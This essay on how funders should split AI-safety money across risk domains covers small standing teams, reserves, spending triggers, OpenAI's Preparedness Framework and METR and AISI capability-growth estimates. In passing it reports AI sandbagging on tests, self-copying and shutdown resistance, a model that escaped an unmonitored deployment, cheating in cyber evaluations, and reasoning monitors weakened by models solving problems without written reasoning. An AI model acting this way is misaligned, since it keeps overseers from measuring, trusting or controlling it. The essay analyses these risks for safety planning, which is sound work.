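Other sources support the general idea more than any particular number. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a well-known result by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb on information security spending. Under broad assumptions, an organisation should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it expects without protection, because the last weaknesses are the most expensive to remove. But the result assumes diminishing returns, so it isn't evidence for them. It also concerns a single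 organisation, whereas much of the money for AI safety pays for research that many organisations can use.

Economists face the same difficulty with the largest risks. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the same exponential form as the two-domain example but adds a part of the risk that no spending can remove. Jones's baseline is that spending can remove half the risk, but Jones also tries every share from none to all, which suggests how little anyone knows about the true share. In the two-domain example at pB = 0.3, the best split would become even if spending could remove only half the risk in A but all of the risk in B.

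For alignment research, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that returns may diminish as researchers solve the easier problems first. Yet its rough estimate that each year of research reduces existential risk by about one percentage point assumes steady progress for 50 years. Returns may also fall as a funder makes more grants. *Regranting in 2026* argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants would be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because any one person knows only so many researchers and projects. This claim supports the scheme the piece was written to promote, which gives individuals money to pass on, but the mechanism is plausible. If it is right, a funder could slow the decline in returns by hiring grantmakers with different expertise, and a virologist would probably be more useful than another software specialist.

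Diminishing returns to a domain as a whole seem very likely, but the rate could differ a great deal between domains. To check how much this matters, we can return to the simpler assumption that each doubling of a budget brings the same benefit, which makes the best split proportional to each domain's expected damage. B then gets 3.3 units at pB = 0.3, the same as before, and 1.4 units at pB = 0.1, up from 0.5. So the exact shape of the curve matters less when the two risks are fairly similar than when one looks much smaller.

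### When experience makes work cheaper

If effort in a domain becomes more productive as experience accumulates, that is a reason to concentrate it rather than spread it. For example, a team that has tested models for biological risks for three years will probably do the fourth year's work better and faster than a new team would.

Way, Lafond and colleagues (2018), in *Wright meets Markowitz*, study this conflict for competing technologies, with clean energy in mind. They combine Harry Markowitz's theory of financial portfolios with Wright's law, an observation from aircraft manufacturing that the cost of making something falls by a constant percentage each time total past production doubles. If a technology has a cost of c₀ and past production of z₀, making q more units changes its cost to:

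c₁ = c₀ × (z₀/(z₀ + q))^α × e^η

The exponent α sets the speed of learning, and η is a random shock that may raise or lower the cost. With α = 0.5, each doubling of experience cuts the cost by about 29%. Suppose a buyer needs two more units and can choose between two identical technologies, each with a cost of 2 and past production of 1. Without shocks, buying both units from one technology costs 2.31 in total, while buying one from each costs 2.83 because splitting the order wastes some of the learning.

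The shocks are a reason to split the investment anyway, since the chosen technology might disappoint. Way and colleagues look for the split that minimises expected cost plus a penalty for variance, which is larger for more risk-averse buyers. A buyer with no risk aversion always chooses a single technology, while a very cautious buyer holds a balanced mix. Between these extremes, two quite different portfolios can have almost equal value, and a small change in the estimates can switch the best choice from one to the other. In one case the best split is roughly 80 to 20, but an error of 0.02 in the learning exponent is enough to change which technology should get the larger share. Nobody can measure safety teams' learning rates anywhere near that precisely.

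Part of this carries over to safety research. Experience makes teams more productive, and starting in a new domain is worthwhile only if the funder intends to support enough work there. Way and colleagues compare a cheap, mature technology with an expensive new one whose cost falls faster with experience. With their numbers, investing in the new technology makes sense only if total demand is at least 20 times that technology's past production. Similarly, a one-year grant to a handful of persuasion researchers may achieve little if nobody plans to fund a second year.

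The conclusion that a risk-neutral buyer should choose only one option depends on the technologies being perfect substitutes, an assumption Way and colleagues call essential to their model. It does not apply here, because a country can get its electricity from the sun or the wind, but a funder who needs protection against both viruses and hackers can't get it all from whichever defence is cheaper. This difference also explains why the size of the programme has opposite effects in the two models. Higher demand leads their buyer to concentrate, because there is more to gain from learning and either technology can meet the whole demand. A larger budget leads the funder in the two-domain example to spread, because the danger in A eventually becomes small while the danger in B remains.

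The model is more useful for choosing between rival methods within a domain, such as two ways of detecting new pathogens. Way and colleagues also find that diversifying helps less when the same shocks affect both options. Two detection methods that depend on the same laboratory supplies, for instance, would be a poor hedge.

### Are the teams too small to matter?

Perhaps the most practical objection is that spreading money leaves every domain with a team too small to accomplish anything. Three people may be unable to build a test, recruit participants, run the study and advise a government on the results. Neither model accounts for this, because in both, even a tiny amount of money produces something useful.

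Suppose that in the two-domain example, A already has working teams, but B needs some initial spending on recruitment and equipment before any further money reduces the risk. At pB = 0.3, working on B remains worthwhile as long as this setup cost is below about 2 units, a fifth of the budget. At pB = 0.1, a setup cost of just 0.05 units makes working on B a mistake. The half-unit hedge, which barely helped before, is therefore the first thing a funder should give up.

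A setup cost also increases the amount B should get if it gets anything. With a setup cost of 1 unit and pB = 0.3, B's best allocation rises from 3.3 units to 3.8. As the cost rises further, the best allocation grows to about 4.3 units and then drops to zero. The funder should therefore pay for a proper team or none, and a modest change in circumstances can change which is better.

The objection weakens as the total budget grows, because the setup cost stays the same. If the budget doubles to 20 and B needs 2 units of setup, spreading leaves an expected loss of 14.0, compared with 31.1 for concentrating on A. *About me and Manifund* puts spending on AI safety in 2025 at very roughly $100 million to $500 million. If a viable team had ten people and cost $3 million a year, a plausible but invented figure, $300 million would support 100 teams, or 20 in each of five domains. The minimum differs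 between domains, since laboratories that handle dangerous organisms cost far more, but money alone doesn't seem to force the field as a whole to choose just one.

People are a tighter constraint. If only 15 researchers in the world can run a good study of AI persuasion, dividing them among five organisations could leave no organisation with a working team. But this is a reason to keep specialists together, not to move them into cyber defence, where much of their experience would be wasted. A funder can support several subjects while each researcher spends a career on one.

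Small donors are in a similar position to individual researchers. Someone with $500,000 should probably support one team properly, and the field can still be diversified if other donors choose differently. But they may choose alike, because they all see the same news about which capability is growing fastest. Krakovna's test was about research assumptions, but it is useful for donors too. A donor should ask what the existing work fails to cover, and give extra weight to a good team that few others would fund.

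Teams also need steady funding. Tomasik's *When should altruists be financially risk averse* notes that a start-up with few possible funders needs enough money to get going, and that even a windfall of millions would take a long time to turn into a larger organisation. A funder who halves every team's budget in a bad year and doubles it in a good one could therefore lose experienced staff without being able to replace them quickly. If there is too little money to keep every team at a workable size, it is better to shrink none of them and entirely leave the domain where a viable team would prevent the least expected harm for its cost.

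## The case for small standing teams and money held in reserve

A funder who can't afford a full programme in every domain could still pay for a few specialists in each, including those that look stalled. The specialists would regularly measure the relevant AI capability, while the funder held some money back and decided in advance which test result would release it. If persuasion scores started to climb, a team of five could grow to forty without the funder first having to find a leader, design a test and cancel other grants. This costs less than running every programme at full size and should be quicker than starting from nothing, but it works only if the tests detect real changes in capability, the trigger is set at the right level, and the reserve is large enough and available when needed.

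### What a small team is worth

Economists call the main benefit *option value*. A small payment now keeps open a choice that would otherwise disappear or become more expensive. For example, someone who pays a deposit to hold a house for a month can take that month to decide whether to buy it.

Invented figures can show when this is worthwhile. Suppose a stalled capability might revive within five years. A full defence costs $60 million and prevents $300 million of harm if it is ready in time. If the funder waits until the growth is obvious and then starts from nothing, the defence costs the same but arrives late and prevents only $100 million. A small team costs $15 million over the five years and lets the funder expand in time. The table gives the expected benefit minus the expected cost, in millions of dollars.

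| Chance of revival | Build the full defence now | Keep a small team, expand if needed | Wait, then start from nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −45 | −3 | 2 |
| 20% | 0 | 33 | 8 |
| 50% | 90 | 105 | 20 |
| 90% | 210 | 201 | 36 |

At a 20% chance of revival, the funder pays $15 million for the team and an expected $12 million for expansion, and prevents an expected $60 million of harm. The small team is the best choice when that chance is between 7.5% and 75%. Below that range, revival is too unlikely to justify the team's salaries. Above it, the funder is so likely to need the full defence that it makes sense to build it at the start.

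The team's value also depends on how long a new one would take to form. If a defence started from nothing could still prevent $290 million of harm, the small team would not be worth its $15 million, whatever the chance of revival. Small teams therefore make most sense in domains where expertise takes years to build, and least where a funder could quickly hire good software engineers.

A reserve can be much smaller than the total cost of the programmes it might have to pay for. Suppose there are five stalled domains like the one in the table, each with an independent 20% chance of reviving. Building all five defences now would cost $300 million. But the chance that no more than two domains revive is 94%, so a reserve of $120 million would usually be enough. If all five tended to revive together, the same reserve would fall short about one time in five.

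Redwood Research had capacity in place before anyone knew exactly what it would be for. Coefficient Giving gave it $36 million in November 2025, eight months before OpenAI needed outside investigators for the Hugging Face breach. Alexander Berger said in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that this kind of organisation would not exist without philanthropy and that regulators could later hire its staff. The grant pays for much more than a skeleton team, though, so the example supports building expertise early more than it supports keeping teams small.

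### How OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities

AI companies already use parts of this plan. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for testing and restricting dangerous models, gives the closest attention to three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research itself). A capability qualifies only if it creates a risk of harm that is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

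A second group, the Research Categories, is closer to the idea of a small standing team. These capabilities could contribute to severe harm but don't meet all five criteria, in some cases because nobody can measure them rigorously yet. They include sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. OpenAI promises to work out how each could lead to harm, develop better tests and review the findings periodically. It also names a possible response in advance, which for self-copying is to promote the capability to a Tracked Category.

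Persuasion is in neither group. OpenAI tracked it under the first version of the framework, but announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying with its products, set rules for how its models behave, and investigate influence operations. In passages quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the company also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm.

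Critics objected that OpenAI was paying less attention to persuasion just as models were getting better at it. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quoted Oren Etzioni, founder of an organisation that detects manipulated media, who called the change a mistake "given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs". Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution said persuasion could be especially dangerous to children and to people in authoritarian states. But a safety researcher who asked not to be named found the decision reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and its harms are less clear-cut than those of a chemical weapon.

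thezvi makes a more fundamental objection. Harm from persuasion might be irreversible even if it happened slowly, because people whom a model had convinced would not want to undo it. The first version of the framework had described a Critical level at which a model could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Society could hardly be expected to repair that afterwards, and a company that waits until the danger is established may have waited too long.

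OpenAI has good reasons not to block a model's release over a persuasion score. Those reasons are much weaker grounds for having no Research Category, since those categories exist partly for risks that are hard to measure. The main obstacle is probably the definition of severe harm, which covers deaths, injuries and financial losses, so a stolen election might not qualify however much it damaged a country. OpenAI did say it would keep studying persuasive capabilities, which preserves some expertise, but it gave up a published threshold at which it would have to act.

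Google DeepMind made the opposite choice in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to the dangers covered by its safety framework. A funder deciding which domains need a standing team would reach a different answer about persuasion depending on which company's list they used.

### Where to set the trigger

In the example above, a trigger that is too sensitive wastes $60 million on an unnecessary expansion, while one that is too strict delays the defence and loses $200 million of protection. If new test results suggest that a capability has started growing but the team isn't sure, expanding is worthwhile when the chance that the growth is real is above about 23%. The funder should therefore act well before the evidence is conclusive, and expect many of its alarms to be false.

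OpenAI has used a similarly low standard of proof. Under its framework, a model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached Critical. It tightened security, extended its monitoring and paused work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements.

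This alarm was correct. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, Astra had used previously unknown flaws to break out of a browser's protections and take full control of a well-defended operating system. If the company had waited for that confirmation, it would have been developing the model under weaker controls for more than three weeks.

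Yet OpenAI's response was not ready when the trigger was met. The 2025 framework required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but the framework did not list them. The company therefore designed many of them during the emergency. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes great cost and delay as engineers moved research into more secure environments. A funder could avoid some of this by having the small team write the expansion plan beforehand, including whom to hire and what to build first.

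The two thresholds were also close together in time. OpenAI released its first model at the High level for cybersecurity in February 2026, about six months before it suspected that Astra was Critical. Anyone building a defence that takes two years would have had to start long before the first threshold. OpenAI partly recognises this problem in its rules on AI self-improvement, under which it should already have made significant progress by High on the larger safety investments needed at Critical.

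The Critical threshold for self-improvement has a different flaw. One way to reach it is for AI to produce each new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks, for several months. thezvi calculates that at least three generations, and probably four, would pass before anyone could be sure that the threshold had been crossed. The framework has an earlier sign, the arrival of a superhuman AI research scientist, but thezvi thinks that is also set too high. The first version of the framework had four levels instead of two, and the lower ones let people describe gradual growth. A funder who wants time to expand a team needs such intermediate levels.

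Frequent false alarms are harmful, because donors may stop believing them and specialists hired for an emergency that never comes may leave. The funder can limit this harm by expanding in stages. It might pay for more testing after the first warning, five more staff after the second, and the full programme only after a confirmed result. OpenAI's monitoring system follows the same principle on a much shorter timescale. If staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity and can then investigate further.

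### When the tests miss the change

A well-chosen trigger is useless if the test result never reaches it. In the earlier example, with a 20% chance of revival, the small team is worth having only if it has at least a 37.5% chance of detecting a revival in time when one happens. Below that, the funder would do better to save the salaries and start late.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered most dangerous. That is sensible when monitoring takes a lot of computing power, and the new system uses roughly 20% as much as what it monitors. But if a company monitors less where it expects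 less danger, underestimating a model also removes the best chance of discovering the mistake. A standing team should therefore spend part of its budget checking models it expects to be harmless.

Tests can also become too easy to measure further progress. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, so the result couldn't show how much better it was than its predecessor. OpenAI also suspected that some of the answers had been in the model's training data, and it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. A small team in a stalled domain would also need to build new tests from time to time, because flat scores on a published test that is no longer useful could be mistaken for a capability that has stopped growing.

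Sandbagging is a harder problem, because a model that deliberately underperforms could look stalled when it isn't. OpenAI's framework suggests either getting the model to show its full ability or assuming the highest level it might plausibly have. The second option reduces the risk of missing a revival but makes false alarms more common. Tests also can't cover a danger that nobody has thought of. The first version of the framework had a category for "unknown unknowns", which thezvi regrets losing. A funder's equivalent would be to leave some of the reserve untied to any named trigger, so that a specialist who notices something strange can investigate it.

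The teams also have to last long enough to notice new risks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and had divided the work among senior staff in existing teams. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied this, saying the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to the company's head of safety.

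Whichever account is right, having a leader for each subject fits small standing teams quite well, but someone still has to compare the domains and decide which should expand. OpenAI's statement listed no leader for persuasion, so it is unclear who would ask for more staff if that capability started to improve. The April 2025 categories also may not last. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. A funder who borrows a company's thresholds should write down its own copy, or the company could change the funder's trigger without the funder's agreement.

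### Will the reserve still be there?

A reserve is hard to keep unspent because good uses for the money keep appearing. A funder with $120 million in reserve in the summer of 2026 would have had strong reasons to spend it on cyber defence, but would then have had nothing left to respond with if capabilities in biology or persuasion began growing quickly again. The funder could protect the reserve by placing it in a separate fund whose trustees may release it only when an agreed trigger is met. This restriction would also make mistakes in the triggers harder to fix, so the trustees would need some discretion.

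Reserves of computing power are harder to protect than reserves of money. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured on one branch of alignment research over four years. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, mentions this pledge and notes that such promises are hard to enforce. Outsiders can detect large amounts of computing, but they can't easily tell whether a company is using it to make models safer or more capable.

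Even a well-protected reserve can't be spent faster than people can find good uses for it. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants for AI safety. If they distributed $1 billion a year, each would be responsible for roughly $17 million to $33 million. Expanding into a neglected domain is especially slow. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, finding people to fill gaps that have attracted no good applications takes far more staff time per dollar than Coefficient Giving's other AI grantmaking, and the funder closed an open call for proposals to make time for it. The reserve should therefore include some grantmakers' time, or at least a current list of people the small team would want to hire.

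Holding money back also delays research, which then has less time to be useful. But the money can earn interest, and some research becomes obsolete as AI methods change. A funder could model these tradeoffs to calculate how much to spend each year, but the answer would depend heavily on when the funder expected dangerous AI to arrive, and it would be reliable only if that funder controlled most of the money. When there are several funders, each has to guess what the others will do, and all of them might hold back in the hope that someone else will pay.

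Such calculations can contain errors that are easy to miss. Suppose a modeller assumes that spending x achieves x^0.5 before a clear warning and x^0.8 after it. A $10 million grant then looks twice as productive after the warning as before it if x is measured in millions of dollars, but 126 times as productive if x is measured in dollars. The choice of unit should make no difference, so a funder should test for this kind of error before trusting a recommended spending schedule.

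Gan's model gives a more careful argument for spending early. In it, an AI company divides its computing power among making models more capable, making them safer, and serving customers. In the main scenario, the company starts with 5% of its computing power on safety and has a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months. Moving computing power from customers to safety, especially near the beginning, reduces that chance to 51%, and customers lose no more than 11.5% of the value of their services over the period. Moving it early helps because safety knowledge reduces every later danger. The percentages follow from assumptions about risk and are not forecasts.

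Gan also asks how much is lost by fixing these shares before anyone knows how safety research works, and compares a fixed rule chosen in advance with the best fixed rule for someone who already knew. The loss is small unless safety research also makes models more capable. In that case, learning about the side effect matters more because it changes which divisions of computing power are feasible.

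Applied to grants, Gan's result would mean that a funder gains little by waiting for more information. That is a good reason not to delay work on a danger the funder already expects, but a much weaker reason to give up a reserve that could go to any of several domains. Gan models one company's computing power and one danger, loss of control, whereas a funder choosing among risk domains needs to know which danger is coming. Computing power can also move between safety projects far more easily than specialists can.

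### Reserves that depend on AI companies

Much of the money that might fill these reserves comes from shares in AI companies. Berger's projection of about $40 billion a year in new giving assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would sell shares to the public. Berger also told Smith that Coefficient Giving had "basically no idea" how much of that money it would handle.

Anthropic has since gone public, which makes its staff's wealth easier to donate but doesn't protect it from a fall in the share price. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked people familiar with the field how likely it was that leading AI companies would lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One reported an estimate of 10% from Claude and said their own guess would have been higher. Chen suspects that several of the largest individual funders of AI safety are also heavily exposed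 to AI, including Dustin Moskovitz, whose family's fortune has supplied most of Coefficient Giving's money.

A 10% chance of an 80% fall lowers a reserve's expected value by only 8%, but the loss would come all at once and would affect most other funders too. The $120 million reserve in the earlier example would shrink to $24 million, less than half the cost of expanding a single team.

One of the people Chen consulted suggested that it might be acceptable for a reserve held in AI shares to lose value if AI slowed down, because safety funding could be worth much less in that world. This has some merit, since if share prices rise when AI advances quickly, the reserve grows along with the need for it. But prices can also fall while the danger remains. Chen mentions that a government could shut down Anthropic in favour of a rival, and competition could make powerful models so cheap that nobody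 profits from them. A serious AI disaster might lower share prices and trigger an expansion of the safety teams at the same time.

A funder can guard against this without selling all its shares. In the five-domain example, $195 million in cash or short-term government bonds would pay for five years of the small teams and two full expansions. The rest could stay in shares, as long as no team's salaries depended on them.

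## Do growth rates predict the next few years?

Funders need to know how fast a capability will improve, whether they follow growth or hold a reserve and must set the trigger for spending it early enough. Researchers have measured growth most carefully for software and cyberattack tasks. Capability in both has kept rising, as the trends implied, but the most-watched estimate of the doubling time for cyberattack capability fell by about 40% within three months.

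### How researchers estimate a doubling time

The usual method comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, which explains it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed to get the length of the task. Where it has no reliable timings, it relies on experts' estimates. A model then attempts every task six times. Its chance p of completing a task of length t roughly follows this curve:

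p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how sharply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task, so its 80% time horizon is one hour.

The horizon can hide very uneven performance across tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

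The last step is to plot the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve. If the longest horizon rises from one hour to six in a year, it has doubled about 2.6 times, which gives a doubling time of 4.6 months. METR chose an exponential because it fitted models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. It rejected an S-shaped curve because growth had shown no sign of slowing and tiny differences in the early data would have produced very different ceilings. The fitted curve therefore can't be used to predict when growth will end.

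### The British cyber estimates

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has applied this method to cyberattacks. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it put the doubling time at 4.7 months. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed well above both trends, with some of the largest jumps AISI had seen since it began testing. In May AISI could not tell whether these results were part of a faster trend or an isolated break.

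The first revision is a little less dramatic than it looks. The UK AI Security Institute published the 8-month figure as an upper bound, so growth might already have been faster. That estimate also seems to draw on models going back to early 2023, while the 4.7-month figure covers only the period since late 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, appeared. A single curve fitted to slow growth followed by fast growth gives a rate between the two.

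Even the newer figure is based on limited data. The institute had actual human completion times for only a little over a third of its tasks. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer, and few of the human timings were for those. Mythos Preview completed all six every time and GPT-5.5 completed five every time, so the institute could not tell where either model would start to fail. However, the estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one pre-Mythos model, since leaving them out one at a time gives doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

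A more serious problem is that the institute limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The limit makes results comparable over time, but it restricts newer models most, because they make better use of extra computing. Longer tasks also need more tokens, so the limit cuts off the longest ones first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that when testers raised the limit to 50 million, the leading 80% horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, and the trend for models released over the past year became about 60% steeper. If a capability that doubles every 4.7 months had a trend 60% steeper, it would double every 2.9 months. A well-funded attacker has no reason to stop at 2.5 million tokens, so the capped estimate is probably too reassuring for anyone planning a defence.

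Cheating could also cause errors in the other direction, by making models look more capable than they are. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reported on 1 December that these two models had broken into AISI's hardest practice network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The network has stronger security than the one Mythos Preview first completed in the spring, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so ordinary users would not get the same performance. This newest result is strong evidence that capability kept rising after April, but nobody can calculate a growth rate from it because the success rate went straight from zero to 100% of completed runs.

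### Other estimates for cyberattack and software

Independent researchers have used METR's method on other sets of cyber tasks. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes a June 2025 estimate of the doubling time, about 5 months, based on five existing tests. This faster figure was already available when the British institute settled on 8 months. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, worked with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

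For software tasks, the British institute calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. This is close to the institute's own cyber figure, but the agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because METR's tasks include some cybersecurity and both organisations test many of the same models. METR's rate also depends on its choice of tasks. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reports that when METR added longer tasks and changed its testing software in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

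| Estimate | Tasks | Period | Doubling time | Time to grow 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder, on Lyptus | cyber | since 2019 | 9.8 months | 39 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, November 2025 | cyber | early 2023 to mid-2025 | 8 months | 32 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus | cyber | since 2024 | 5.7 months | 23 months |
| Peters | cyber | up to June 2025 | about 5 months | 20 months |
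| UK AI Security Institute, February 2026 | cyber | since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 19 months |
| *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* | software | since 2023 | 4.3 months | 17 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, from METR's data | software | since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 17 months |

### Right about direction, wrong about dates

In one respect, these revisions support people who follow growth. A funder who moved money into cyber defence in late 2025, believing that cyber capability was doubling every 8 months, was right that the danger was growing quickly. Every later measurement has strengthened the case for that decision.

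However, the funder's schedule would have been badly wrong. If a capability has to grow 16-fold before it becomes dangerous, and a defence takes two years to build, then with a doubling time of 8 months the defence is ready eight months early. With a doubling time of 4.7 months it is about five months late, and with 2.9 months it is about a year late.

The starting level is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This makes sense because overestimating every human time by the same factor raises the whole curve without making it steeper. At 4.7 months per doubling, an error that large in the current level shifts the estimated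 date of danger by nearly six months. METR may also have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time too, and the analysis could not rule this out.

### Trend lines against expert judgement

Few studies directly compare trend lines with expert forecasts on these tests, and neither method was more accurate in all of them. In 2025 the trend did better. The AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen fairly compelling arguments that more reinforcement learning could bring the 50% horizon on METR's tasks to 8 hours by that August. GPT-5 reached a little over 2 hours. Growth had sped up, with the doubling time falling from 185 days in 2024 to about 135 in 2025, but there was no very large jump.

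In early 2026, AI progress outpaced both the long-run trend and an expert forecast that allowed for faster growth. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, but Cotra had raised the figure in case growth was accelerating. In February, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, more than twice the record set by a model released ten weeks earlier. By March, Cotra expected more than 100 hours by December. The February measurement is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra also had other evidence, including agents that had completed precisely specified programming jobs that would take people weeks or months. Extending METR's recent rate of one doubling every 131 days would have given about 40 hours,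 which would be more accurate than either January figure if Cotra's March estimate is roughly right.

Extrapolation was further off for models' ability to solve problems without writing out their reasoning. This ability matters for safety because some monitors work by reading that reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, researchers forecast a time horizon of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the new model's horizon is probably already 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra came close to a full score on these tests, but even the low end of the paper's wider range, 8 minutes, exceeds the 2028 forecast.

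Some forecasters expected growth to slow instead. In early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of computing budgets. By November, the evidence suggested that growth had sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The predicted slowdown could also still happen in 2027.

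On this small record, extending the most recent growth rate seems a better starting point than extending the long-run rate or betting on a sudden leap or slowdown. This method is much more useful for the next six months than for the next three years. If a funder can't tell whether the doubling time is 3 months or 6, the forecast is uncertain by a factor of 2 after six months and 64 after three years.

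### Comparing domains without a common unit

Ranking domains by growth is harder still, because researchers measure them in different ways. The British institute measures cyberattack ability by task length, but it scores much of its biology testing against people with doctorates. On questions about what has gone wrong in a biology experiment, the experts scored 44% and the best models scored about 83%. The models' score can rise by only another fifth before it reaches 100%, however much they improve. How fast it seems to grow also depends on whether researchers count correct answers or mistakes. A rise from 83% to 91.5% would add about a tenth to the correct answers but halve the mistakes.

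Studies of persuasion usually report how many percentage points people's opinions move after they talk to a model. Suppose that figure rises from 5 points to 10 while a cyber time horizon rises from one hour to two. Both have doubled, but this doesn't show that the two dangers have grown equally. Without a common unit, researchers can't check whether the domain that grows fastest one year usually grows fastest the next.

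Some important abilities have no growth rate. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated its software measurements to include work that calls for judgement, such as designing a new test of AI ability. Models kept improving exponentially on tasks that a computer can check, but METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models were rated "borderline above the bar" on work that calls for judgement, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This progress can't be expressed as a doubling time. Planning a long influence campaign may be similarly hard to score, so a funder who ranks domains by growth could overlook it.

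Growth rates would be hard to compare even if every domain used the same unit. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If cyber tasks also get little harder between about 2 and 30 minutes, that may explain some of the rapid growth in 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Progress in another domain could look slow only because its models had not reached a similar range yet.

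### Growth and distance from danger

When one capability is closer to being dangerous than another, an error in one growth rate can change which becomes dangerous first. Suppose capability A must double four times before it is dangerous, while capability B must double one and a half times. If B doubles every 16 months, it becomes dangerous after 24 months. If A doubles every 8 months, it takes 32 months, so B is more urgent. If A doubles every 4.7 months, it takes about 19 months and becomes dangerous first. A ranking by growth rate puts A first in both cases, so it would have been wrong if the institute's November estimate of 8 months had been correct.

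Danger also depends on who can use a capability. AISI found that the best models anyone can download trail the leading ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. For a harm that begins when criminals can run a model without its maker's safeguards, this gap may be a better guide than a growth curve. Once a leading model crosses the dangerous level, a funder can expect a downloadable one to follow within months, without guessing how fast the leading models will improve after that.

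### When a full score looks like a stall

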